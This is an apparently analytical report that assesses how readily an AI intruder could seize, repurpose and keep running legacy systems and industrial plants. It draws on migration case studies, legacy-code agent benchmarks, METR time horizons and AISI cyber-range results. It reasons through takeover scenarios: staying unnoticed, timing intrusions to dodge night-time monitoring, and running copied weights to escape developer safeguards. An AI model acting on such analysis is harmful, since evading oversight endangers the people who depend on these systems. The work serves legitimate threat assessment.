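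The bank did not return to normal until 10 December 2018. In its annual results, TSB (2019) reported post-migration costs of £330.2 million and provisionally expected to recover £153.0 million of that from SABIS. Tech Monitor puts the cost at £366 million. The two regulators later fined the bank a total of £48.65 million.

The faults at TSB were in the configuration, capacity and code of the new platform. Nobody there misread an old COBOL program, although people often cite the case as a warning about legacy systems. The case shows that a large system can behave in ways its builders did not predict from the parts, and that they may find this out only under real load. TSB believed that its two data centres had the same settings. An AI agent with access to both could probably have compared them faster than a human team, if it had thought to check.

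The failure was also avoidable. Computer Weekly's *TSB programme pulled apart in report on IT meltdown* quotes IBM, which helped with the repairs, on a comparable bank migration. The team on that project ran several trial migrations, reversed them, fixed the problems, and then opened the new system to small groups before everyone else. Successful migrations rarely get a public inquiry, so a collection of inquiries makes the work look harder than it usually is.

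### Google's second kind of processor

A processor's instruction set is the list of basic operations it can carry out. Programs built for one instruction set won't run directly on a processor with another, so this is one of the plainest ways in which computer systems differ. Google's servers mostly used the x86 instruction set, and the company wanted its software to run on Arm processors as well. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) describes the migration.

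By the time they wrote, Google had moved about 30,000 packages (bundles of software ready to install). The full job would cover more than 100,000 packages and billions of lines of code, but Google found that it could make good use of the Arm machines without moving everything. Small teams began by moving a few of its largest systems by hand, including the databases Spanner and Bigtable. The engineers had expected an enormous task, and at first almost nothing in a package would often build for the new processor. Then a few simple fixes to components that many programs shared would get most of it working.

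Christopher and colleagues used one of Google's language models to sort the migration's 38,156 recorded changes. About 84% were to build and configuration files, which tell Google's tools how to assemble a program and where to run it. Changes to the programs' own code made up about 1% of the total and less than 4% of the altered lines. Most of the obstacles were small: tests that passed only if both processors gave exactly the same decimal result, memory limits set for x86, and rules that prevented jobs from starting on Arm machines. A few were harder, such as code written by hand for x86 or timing errors that had not shown up on x86 processors.

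Google's tools generated almost 84% of the changes automatically, but these contained only 14% of the altered lines, because a typical automatic change added one line to a settings file and some manual changes were huge. Neither percentage measures effort. Deleting an old tool accounted for 57,000 lines and was trivial, while a timing fault that needs only a two-line fix may take days to find. Christopher and colleagues don't give the total hours people spent, but they thank well over a hundred colleagues by name.

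They also built an AI agent to fix builds and tests that the other tools could not, and it repaired 30% of 245 past problems.

Google moved programs from x86 to Arm processors under close to ideal conditions. It had their source code in one place, with automated tests for most of it, and any engineer could test any program on either type of processor. Google had also run its software on dozens of types of processor before Arm, so its systems were already designed to handle some variety. When a program moved to Arm, a tool compared its errors and crashes with those of the x86 version. If the Arm version did worse, the tool barred the program from Arm, notified its owners and tried again after 30 days. In one large group of applications, Google had to reverse the move for 1.8% in early testing and for less than 0.8% in the final phase.

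Most importantly, the software had to do the same job as before. Google's experience is good evidence that differences between processors are a modest obstacle for anyone with source code and tests, but it offers no comparable evidence about how hard it is to change what software is for.

### Whether the comparison is fair

An intruder that only wants general use of a system can ignore nearly everything that made these projects expensive, such as moving five million accounts or reproducing decades of tax law. Google's experience is the part of the record that does apply. It suggests that a new kind of processor would not delay the intruder for long, particularly since much common software is already available for several kinds. Christopher and colleagues note that 98% of the packages in Debian, a free operating system, build for RISC-V, an instruction set that Debian adopted officially only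 in 2023.

Functional repurposing is harder to judge. Owners have to keep the service running, preserve the data and comply with the law all at once. MITRE points out that a modernised government system must apply decades of regulations consistently enough to hold up in court. An intruder has no such duty and would not have to pay compensation. Of TSB's £330.2 million, the bank attributes £122.4 million, a little over a third, to extra staff and advice for repairing systems and operations. The rest was redress and the work of handling it, fraud and operational losses, and income the bank gave up.

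But an intruder who needs to stay unnoticed still has some of those duties. TSB's internet banking was live by 6pm on the Sunday. About forty customers reported that they could see other people's finances, and at 7pm the bank shut down digital banking. Customers complain about mistakes that no monitoring software would flag, so a repurposed payments system would have to keep serving them correctly for as long as the intruder wanted to keep it.

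The difficulty also depends on the size of the change. TSB replaced an entire platform, while an intruder might alter only one function, which would be easier than the owners' records suggest. Those records are a better guide to how hard it would be to take over all of a bank's processing and run it differently.

Much of the delay in modernising the systems on GAO's list is due to institutional problems rather than the difficulty of old code. In the British survey, half of respondents said that money for dealing with legacy systems frequently went to something else. The driver licensing agency, for instance, had to put off modernisation to pay for changes to electric vehicle policy. An AI wouldn't need to have a budget set aside for the work. Even so, the US Social Security Administration expected an upgrade of its COBOL systems to take three years and about $1 billion with AI's help, according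 to an unnamed source in Insurance Journal. Some committee work also helps owners find out what their systems have to do, and an intruder would need another way to learn that.

Despite these advantages, an intruder would find it harder than the owners to recover from a failure. When one of Google's programs failed on Arm, Google moved it back to x86 and somebody received a bug report. An intruder working on a live system may get no second attempt. If it changed 100 systems, and each change independently had a 0.8% chance of going visibly wrong, the chance of at least one visible failure would be 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. Google was reversing moves at about that 0.8% rate at the end. At its earlier rate of 1.8%, the chance would be 84%. The owner might mistake the failure for an ordinary fault, and the intruder might do better than Google on simple changes. But Google reached those rates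 with source code, tests and years of preparation, for a change that was supposed to leave the programs' behaviour the same.

The owners' experience comes closest to what an AI would face in upkeep, because the faults, failed parts and changing requirements would be much the same. Owners also rely heavily on outside companies. SABIS relied on 85 of them to build and run TSB's platform, and TSB still had to bring in more help after the platform failed. An AI that had shut people out would have to replace those suppliers or do without them. It could abandon many systems, since it might have no use for pensions or current accounts, and the budget shares would then overstate its upkeep burden. But it would still have to maintain the power, cooling and networks that its own machines depended on.

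Repairing a badly damaged system can take far longer than damaging it, even when the owner still has all its staff. In October 2023 attackers encrypted or destroyed a large share of the British Library's servers. Fifteen months later, the library's services were still disrupted, according to the British review.

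## Tests of AI agents on old and unfamiliar code

An AI agent can now rewrite part of an old business system in a few minutes for a few dollars, but the new version often lacks some of the original rules. Which rules are missing matters a good deal for repurposing.

### A shopping-mall system in an hour

The most detailed test on a real legacy system is in *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026). The researchers used Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, on commercial software for managing shopping malls. The software has been in use for over two decades, has more than 200 clients, and is written in Visual Basic 6, a language that Microsoft discontinued in 2008. The researchers chose 12 features from two add-on modules, one that meters the shops' water and energy and one that handles purchasing. The features total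 about 36,000 lines of code.

For each feature, the agent received the old code, which it could read but not edit, and a template for the new version in C#, a modern language. It also received written instructions describing how the old code was organised and how the new code should look. The researchers used a single standard prompt to request the whole migration. The agent could compile, run and revise its own work any number of times, but nobody gave it feedback on the result or asked it to try again. Alves and colleagues warn that their figures don't apply to approaches with several rounds of feedback, which tend to do better.

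They measured behavioural equivalence by counting how many of the old system's rules and database operations the new version preserved. Before the runs, Alves, the engineer who maintains the system, went through the old code and listed 160 rules (validations, calculations and restrictions) and 171 database operations. Afterwards he ran the old and new versions through the same scenarios and compared what each had stored in the database. To judge the rules, he traced both versions' code. A rule counted as preserved only if the new version behaved exactly as the old one did, for instance by rejecting the same invalid inputs for the same reasons. A second engineer judged the 160 rules independently and agreed with him on 149.

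The agent preserved 231 of the 331 items, or 70%.

| Complexity | Features | Database operations preserved | Rules preserved | Overall | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 6 | 100% | 83% | 92% | $1.66 | 2 min 48 s |
| Medium | 4 | 77% | 85% | 81% | $4.97 | 6 min 42 s |
| Complex | 2 | 51% | 42% | 47% | $10.23 | 7 min 38 s |

(The abstract gives the cost of a complex feature as $10.28, but the individual costs average $10.23.) The overall figure counts every item equally, so the two complex features, which contain 130 of the items, lower it. The 12 features' own scores average 80%, but only one feature kept every rule and operation.

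The 12 migrations were cheap, costing $50.29 in total and taking 59 minutes. At the same rate per line, migrating the system's 819,000-line core would cost about $1,150 and take less than a day, though the result would probably be missing a great many rules.

### Two features in detail

"Consumption Types" is one of the simple features. It has 1,155 lines and manages the list of things the mall meters, such as water, energy and gas. The agent spent $1.69 on it and kept all six database operations and seven of the nine rules. One of the lost rules leaves energy out of the list when an optional setting is switched on. The other stops users from deleting certain codes. Some of these are the system's defaults, and another comes from a value the program loads from its database at startup. Neither rule looks like a rule in the old code. Someone trying out the new version might well miss both losses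 until a user deleted a protected code.

"Purchase Request", at 11,896 lines, is the largest feature in the study. Its scores work out to 12 of 33 rules and 20 of 39 database operations. In the old version, saving a request could also e-mail the managers who had to approve it, and the request stayed pending until they acted. The new version saves the request and its items, but always marks the request as open and never e-mails anyone. The main path works, so the feature would look finished in a demonstration.

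The agent spent five and a quarter minutes on this feature and processed 5.9 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. It had processed 7.2 million on a meter-management feature about a quarter of the size, so it may have stopped too early rather than reached the limit of what it could understand.

Of the 100 lost items, the agent reproduced six incorrectly and left out the other 94, although it had been given the code for them. Forty-two of the missing items belonged to neighbouring functions, such as reports and data imports, and ten were links to other modules. The others were individual database operations and rules.

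A rewrite loses any rule the agent overlooks, but an intruder would more likely edit the old program in place, where overlooked rules would keep working. That makes the 47% less discouraging for an intruder than for an owner. But if an agent changed the purchasing routine without noticing the e-mail step, its first request might notify a manager. The agent in this study was weakest on such connections between parts of a system.

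The study covers one company's software, with one model and only two complex features, so the exact percentages could easily differ elsewhere. Alves and colleagues expect the trends to be more stable than the numbers. They also didn't ask a person to do the same migrations, so nobody knows how many of the 331 items a human would have kept in a single pass.

### Finding a rule and reproducing it

Ahmed and Galib (*AgentModernize*, 2026) tested the two halves of the job separately. They divided the job among four agents. The first lists the business rules in the old program. The second turns the list into a map of operations, with conditions that must hold before and after each one. The third writes a new program from the map, and the fourth tests that program and sends the failures back, for up to three rounds. The old programs were eight invented examples of 195 to 310 lines in COBOL and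 PL/SQL, a database language. Seven imitated telecoms software and one imitated banking software. They contained 106 rules, 42 of which a reader would have to infer from details such as default values and error handling.

With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the agents recovered 92.3% of the rules on average, but the finished programs passed only 23.0% of the tests. Programs written from a single prompt, with no division of labour, passed 12.4%. Ahmed and Galib conclude that the bottleneck is writing the new code rather than understanding the old code.

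Both numbers need some caution. The researchers drew up the list of rules by asking GPT-4o for candidates and editing them by hand, so the list may favour rules that language models find easily. The test scores also look odd. GPT-5.3-Codex, a far stronger model that specialises in code, averaged 7.8% with the four agents and 16.0% from a single prompt, yet it scored 100% on one program. Five of the study's zero scores came from output that wouldn't run because it was prose or mixed two incompatible versions of a library. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the tests. The test setup may therefore account for a good part of the 77% failure rate. The contrast between finding rules and reproducing them still fits the Visual Basic study, where the agent had access to every rule but lost nearly a third of them.

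Sending failures back had erratic effects. It raised the score on a contract-renewal program from zero to 53.3%, but lowered the score on a billing program from 75.8% to 12.1% because repairs to two rules broke seven others. Ahmed and Galib suggest keeping the best version so far instead of always taking the latest, which would be easy to add. The fourth agent also compared the new program with the second agent's map rather than with the old program, so it could not catch a rule that the first agent had missed.

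### COBOL with the answers supplied

Lwin and Kumar (2026), in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, had much better results on longer programs. They used three models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Grok Code Fast 1) to translate several hundred COBOL programs from a NIST test suite, averaging about 1,200 lines, into Python. Between 96% and 97% of the translated programs' test outputs matched the originals. Depending on the model and harness, 87% to 94% of runs produced a program that passed every test.

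The study's main purpose was to compare two harnesses. The first ran its tools in a fixed order, and the second let the model decide what to do next and when to stop. The second had a slightly higher rate of full success (91–94%, against 87–91%) but used up to 3.5 times as many tokens. For one category of program, a successful translation cost over $140 with the second harness and about $40 with the first.

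These scores are much higher than Ahmed and Galib's partly because the models are newer, but also because the programs are unusually easy to work with. NIST's suite checks whether a compiler follows the 1985 COBOL standard, so each program exercises features of the language and comes with the right answers. In Fred Brooks's terms, this tests the accidental complexity of COBOL and almost none of the essential complexity of a bank, such as the special terms it once promised to another company's customers. The suite has also been public for a long time, so the models may have been trained on it. Lwin and Kumar caution that it leaves out the job schedulers, transaction software and data stores that real mainframe programs depend on, and that their scores may overestimate performance on industrial systems. The results are still good evidence that the COBOL language itself no longer does much to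 protect a system from an AI that is new to it.

Writing COBOL is harder for models than reading it, partly because they were trained on so little of it. Most COBOL belongs to companies that don't publish it. For *COBOL-Coder*, Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026) searched the code-hosting site GitHub and collected 31,492 programs that compiled, some only after GPT-4o repaired them. These programs contained 38.4 million tokens. StarCoder2, a general coding model, was trained on 3.3 to 4.3 trillion tokens, about 100,000 times as many.

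Dau and colleagues made up for the shortage with synthetic examples and trained a specialised model. On a set of short COBOL exercises, the model's first attempt was right 49% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-4o. It translated COBOL into Java correctly in up to 84% of cases but Java into COBOL in only 35%, and most other models failed completely at translating Java into COBOL. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these comparisons don't show how well the best models of late 2026 write COBOL. But they suggest that an agent working on a mainframe might be able to understand the payments program before it could safely add to it. They also show that someone with a modest budget can narrow the gap for a neglected language if there is a compiler to check the examples.

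Moving programs between types of processor is a narrower job than translating them, but even there Google's agent repaired fewer than a third of the broken builds and tests it was given.

### How long a task an agent can finish

None of these studies tested the strongest models available in December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The usual way to compare generations of models on software work is the time horizon, which METR introduced in 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the agent is expected to complete successfully half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's on tasks where the agent succeeds.

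METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average of the successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

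where *h* is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls away. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. For an 80% chance, (*t*/*h*)^β has to be a quarter, so if β were 1, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would reach 80% only on tasks of three hours or less. An intruder that can't afford mistakes would care more about the shorter figure.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, the model in the Visual Basic study. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

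METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 130.8 days since 2023. If that rate had continued from February to early December, the horizon would have grown about fivefold, and the best models would succeed half the time at tasks of about 60 hours. Starting from the ends of the confidence interval gives a range of 26 to 330 hours. This is an extrapolation, but it gives some idea of how far the published tests of legacy code lag behind the models.

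*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on the forum LessWrong, found that the trend's doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that the time a task takes people is an uneven guide to its difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

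A horizon is also weak evidence of how an agent would do in a system it knows nothing about. METR designs self-contained tasks with clear success criteria that a computer can check. It compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and warns that someone who already knows a project does far more in that time. An intruding agent would also start without background knowledge, so the comparison suits it in that respect. But legacy systems are rarely self-contained, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

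### Stronger models on messier work

METR has tried to measure some of that mess. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results on 20 November. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models remain weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Even so, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 just above its bar on these tasks, whereas models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

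AI companies' own work is a closer match for private code that has grown over years. OpenAI has reported that its models do less well on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, as Newsroom America also notes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) calculated that, at 80% reliability, METR-style estimates for the same models were 33 times the horizon OpenAI reported for its internal work and 41 times the one Google reported. Naam inferred the METR-style estimates from the models' scores on other benchmarks, as METR had not measured them directly, and the companies' tasks include research as well as programming, so the ratios can't be applied directly to legacy code. They still suggest that the 60-hour extrapolation would be far too high for work inside an unfamiliar organisation.

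The research group Epoch AI had a similar experience on a small scale when it gave six models some of its staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Code that an employer's reviewer would reject as clumsy may still work well enough for an intruder to divert a payment. The shortfall matters more if it comes from models misjudging what a task requires, as the agent did when it left out the approval e-mails, because that kind of mistake can undo an intruder's plan.

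### What makes old code hard for an agent

Code size does not explain the pattern in the Visual Basic study very well. The agent kept 92% of the rules in a 4,158-line feature for negotiating proposals but only 67% in a 926-line feature for managing a list of brands. Size explains even less across studies, since results were far better on NIST's 1,200-line programs than on Ahmed and Galib's 300-line ones, though the studies also used different models.

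Alves and colleagues think that scattered code explains more. The negotiation feature keeps its rules together in a few well-organised files. In the brand feature, a filter that hides invalid records sits in the code behind an on-screen form, and the agent left it out. In a feature for mobile devices, the agent wrote a check that no two devices share an identity number, but the new program never used the check. Big features probably did badly in large part because they have more connections to other parts of the system. Just over half of the 100 losses were neighbouring functions or links to other modules.

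This affects how much an AI could gain by using many copies of itself. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand workers could split them up. The work of reading a large system can partly be split up too. A hundred copies of an agent could each read a different module in a few minutes, without any copy needing a long time horizon. The connections between modules are harder to divide, because someone has to notice that the purchasing module relies on a setting that a different module changes. The Microsoft surveys showed that people also find this difficult.

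Missing specifications are a third possible cause, which these tests barely cover. In every study above, the right answer was in the old code or in existing software tests. No agent had to find out why a rule existed or whether it should still apply. An agent could do very well on these tests and still be unable to answer such questions, which are common in a bank's system.

### Retries and tests

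Retries help a great deal when the agent can reliably tell success from failure. Suppose an agent has a one-in-five chance of getting a feature entirely right, and its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of ten attempts is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The agent can pick out the right one if it has a good set of tests, but without tests it has no way to choose between ten conflicting versions. The attempts also may not be independent, because an agent that overlooks an approval step once may well overlook it every time.

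Human feedback can partly replace tests. Alves and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which rounds of feedback made translated code significantly more faithful to the original. A system's owner can supply that feedback, but an intruder would have to get it elsewhere.

Even good tests miss some problems. SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark, asks models to fix real bugs in open-source Python projects and scores them by running the projects' own tests. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) cites METR's finding that maintainers of such projects would not accept many of the changes that pass.

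An agent that has a copy of the old program can partly check its work by running the old and new versions side by side and looking for differences, much as Alves did with the database. That would probably have exposed many of the losses in the Visual Basic study, and a newer model might do it without being told. But the method works only for behaviour that is supposed to stay the same. Repurposing a system means changing some of its behaviour, and comparison with the old program can't show whether the new behaviour is right or whether a given difference is harmless.

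Every agent in these studies also had the source code. An intruder on a working machine may find only compiled code, and these scores don't measure how much an agent's accuracy would drop without the source code.

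## Tests of AI agents in simulated networks and industrial laboratories

The agents that rewrote old programs had the owner's permission and the source code. Security researchers test agents in conditions closer to an intruder's, where the agent has to explore working machines that nobody has explained to it. At the start of 2026, no AI model had finished the British government's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By November, one model could take control of a much better secured network every time it tried.

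### What a cyber range measures

Many tests of AI hacking use capture-the-flag puzzles, in which an agent looks for a weakness in one isolated program. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) moved on to building its own simulated networks, called cyber ranges, because the puzzles were too simple and artificial. The puzzles also mostly left out the monitoring that a real intruder would face. AISI wanted networks with a realistic layout and a variety of operating systems.

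A range usually consists of virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run real software. Testers give an agent a starting point, a goal, some tools and a token budget, then record how far it gets without help.

Whether an agent finishes an attack depends heavily on how reliably it completes each step. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the agent has the same independent chance of completing each one. It would finish the attack 27% of the time if that chance were 96% (0.96³²), and 52% of the time if it were 98%. This is only an illustration, since real agents can go back and try again, but it shows how a small improvement in a model can produce a sudden jump in its score on a range.

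Scores on separate challenges can be a poor guide to how models perform on a range. In September 2026 the testing company Irregular gave two OpenAI models a set of such challenges. On those that simulated network attacks, the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 94% and the newer GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. But on AISI's hardest range, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed.

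### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI described its first two ranges in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network, and Cooling Tower is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI tested seven models on these ranges, all released between August 2024 and February 2026.

The goal in The Last Ones is to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones for scoring, and that a run may use up to 100 million tokens. AISI first estimated that a human expert would need about 14 hours for the whole attack, and later raised the estimate to about 20.

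Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same amount to the models' progress, and AISI saw no sign of this levelling off. A model's score on a range therefore depends partly on how many tokens the testers allowed it to use.

On Cooling Tower, the best models of February 2026 averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps. This is weak evidence that industrial systems are especially hard for AI, because the steps must be completed in order. An agent that gets stuck on the second step never reaches the later ones, so the average gives almost no information about how well it would have handled them.

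Scores rose quickly in the spring. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished it, but no model had finished Cooling Tower by the start of May, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

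Later that month a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these results and also that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

The rise from three to six successes in ten attempts on the company network could be largely luck. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate of about 26% to 88%. The industrial result is firmer evidence of progress, because no model had managed it before.

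AISI also has a separate set of shorter hacking tasks, from which it calculates a time horizon much as METR does for software work. In February it estimated that the length of task a model could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, revising its November estimate of an eight-month doubling time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend by a wide margin. Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. After that, the tasks were too easy to measure how good the best models were.

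Both ranges were much easier to attack than a real company's network in some respects. The agent began with network access, no one was defending the network, and setting off an alert carried no penalty. From the April result, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it was inside. AISI had also designed these ranges to contain an exploitable path for the models to find. Success shows that an agent can follow such a path, but a well-run network may not contain one.

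### Zero Energy

AISI built its next range, Zero Energy, without a deliberate way in. It spent five months on the work with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to find out whether a model can discover and use an unintended route.

The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate corporate, management and research parts, with many of the protections security specialists recommend. The agent started on a machine connected to the network but had no account on the network. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research part. AISI gave it no further guidance.

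AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The times and costs below come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

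An unrelated fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that the model always succeeds, but if its true success rate were below about 78%, it would complete all twelve less than one time in twenty. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

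How the models worked matters as much as the score. AISI reports that they "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired tools as needed, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. The reverse engineers in Votipka and colleagues' study worked in a similar way. Differences between systems protect against an agent that can only repeat methods it already knows, because each unfamiliar system may defeat it, but an agent that experiments can learn about a system it has never seen.

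But Zero Energy was unfamiliar mainly in how its parts were arranged. Many companies run their networks on the same Microsoft products, and anyone can read thousands of pages about them. A model would have learned a lot about the parts during training, as it would have about the COBOL language, even though it had never encountered this network. The test contains little of the private history that makes a bank's software hard to understand.

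Several details made the range easier to attack than AISI intended or than a careful company's network would be. A mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than planned and let them skip an early stage. AISI turned off one Windows security feature because it did not work well with the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. The success rate, times and costs might all have been worse without these advantages. However, AISI thinks a better harness or a larger budget could have improved the models' results.

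Irregular had found in September that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses, but that this did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". This finding and Zero Energy's can both be right, although they seem to conflict, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. A network with a configuration mistake and older updates may still have openings that Irregular's toughest targets did not.

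AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the same models. The safeguards matter less for an AI acting on its own. If it ran a copy of its own weights on somebody else's machine, any filters the developer had placed around the model would no longer apply. Its training might still lead it to refuse, but a test of ability can't show whether it would.

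The cost of model use is unlikely to stop an intruder, since it took a few hundred dollars to gain access to a network that specialists had spent five months building. But an intruder with access to a research department's computers is still several steps short of being able to do anything useful with the research.

### Industrial equipment in the laboratory

Operational technology should be a harder test of how well AI agents handle diverse systems than an office network. Security specialists interviewed in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) said that the expertise and effort needed to attack these systems have often discouraged hackers, and that AI is lowering this barrier. Some of them work for companies that sell security services, but their explanation can be tested in a laboratory.

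Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that works largely for the US government, tested AI models in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. In one scenario, they started with access at the outer edge of a network and reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. The models navigated unfamiliar systems, changed their approach when blocked, and moved physical equipment within minutes.

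Physical equipment makes this a better test than a pure simulation, because a real controller has quirks that a programmer may not think to simulate. But the laboratory still differs greatly from a working plant such as a water works, where opening a valve could cause a flood. The plant's process runs all day, with operators who know roughly what the readings should be and safety devices that may act independently of the controller. The 16 minutes also exclude the time needed to gain initial access.

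Booz Allen gains commercially if customers believe that AI attackers are dangerous and that its products can stop them. In September 2026 it published a separate report on AI attackers, for which it tested 18 American and Chinese models and found that a leading model could carry out an entire intrusion without human guidance. When Booz Allen (2026) announced the report, it also introduced a product for defending against such attackers. This commercial interest is a reason to want other people to repeat the industrial tests, but hardly a reason to dismiss them, since AISI has nothing comparable to sell and found a similar jump in ability on its own ranges.

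The US Department of Energy's cybersecurity office, CESER, worked with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to develop Stormbreaker, a testbed that could provide an independent check. It is designed to test language models and AI agents in power systems and other operational technology. The July announcement by CESER (2026) describes how the testbed works but gives no results.

CESER's two test methods would work well for studying how differences between systems affect an agent. In configuration transfer, the tester changes one thing, such as the agent's tools or environment, and measures the effect. Testing the same agent in ten different plants would directly show how much a change of equipment lowers its performance. In limit discovery, the tester makes a scenario harder until the model fails. Booz Allen's eight successes out of eight and GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve out of twelve can't show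 where that limit lies, because neither set of results includes a failure.

### Moving a valve and running a water works

To move a valve, an agent has to find the controller and work out which command it accepts. Manufacturers sell the same controllers to many different plants and publish manuals for them, so a language model's training data probably includes a good deal about the device. The task doesn't require knowledge specific to one plant, such as what the valve is for or what pump 3 feeds.

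Cooling Tower has a similar limitation. Its seven steps make up an attack, and an attacker can succeed in attacking an industrial process without being able to run it. The results show that agents can reach industrial equipment and have some effect on it. They don't show that the agents understood the physical process, which may not have been necessary for the objectives they achieved.

Functional repurposing would need a different sort of test. Suppose an AI agent tried to cut a water works' electricity use for a month so that a nearby data centre could have more. It would have to learn how long each tank takes to refill, which districts lose pressure first, and what the night shift does when demand rises in hot weather. If it got one of these wrong, the plant might still run normally for a week before the top floors of a hospital lost water. The agent could learn some of this by watching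 the readings, but a test that ends when a valve moves gives it neither the time nor a reason to do so.

*Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a student project by Ho at Stanford, proposes scoring agents on whether they keep a system available while they look for its weaknesses. Ho tried four models on a web application and a simulated water treatment plant. The project aims to make AI safer for companies that hire people to test their security, but an intruder who wanted to keep using a plant would also need to avoid disrupting it. Redirecting a process is harder than leaving it undisturbed for a limited time, so the project covers only a small part of what repurposing a plant would require.

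The tests suggest that unfamiliar equipment is a small obstacle to gaining access. If an agent needs a quarter of an hour for each new set of industrial equipment, having to deal with many different sets will not slow it much, particularly when several copies can work at once. A test of a single laboratory does not show that the time is always so short. A plant with a rare controller whose only manual is on paper could take far longer, and nobody has published a distribution of these times.

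### Defenders, lasting control and upkeep

Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had software that watched for malicious activity on individual machines, but it had no security team or AI system to respond to incidents. The median run took about 15.4 hours, so an agent that started at 5 p.m. would finish at about 8:24 the next morning. That might be early enough to avoid a response at a company without a night shift. A bank that monitors its network around the clock could have disconnected the machine by midnight if the agent had done something noticeable.

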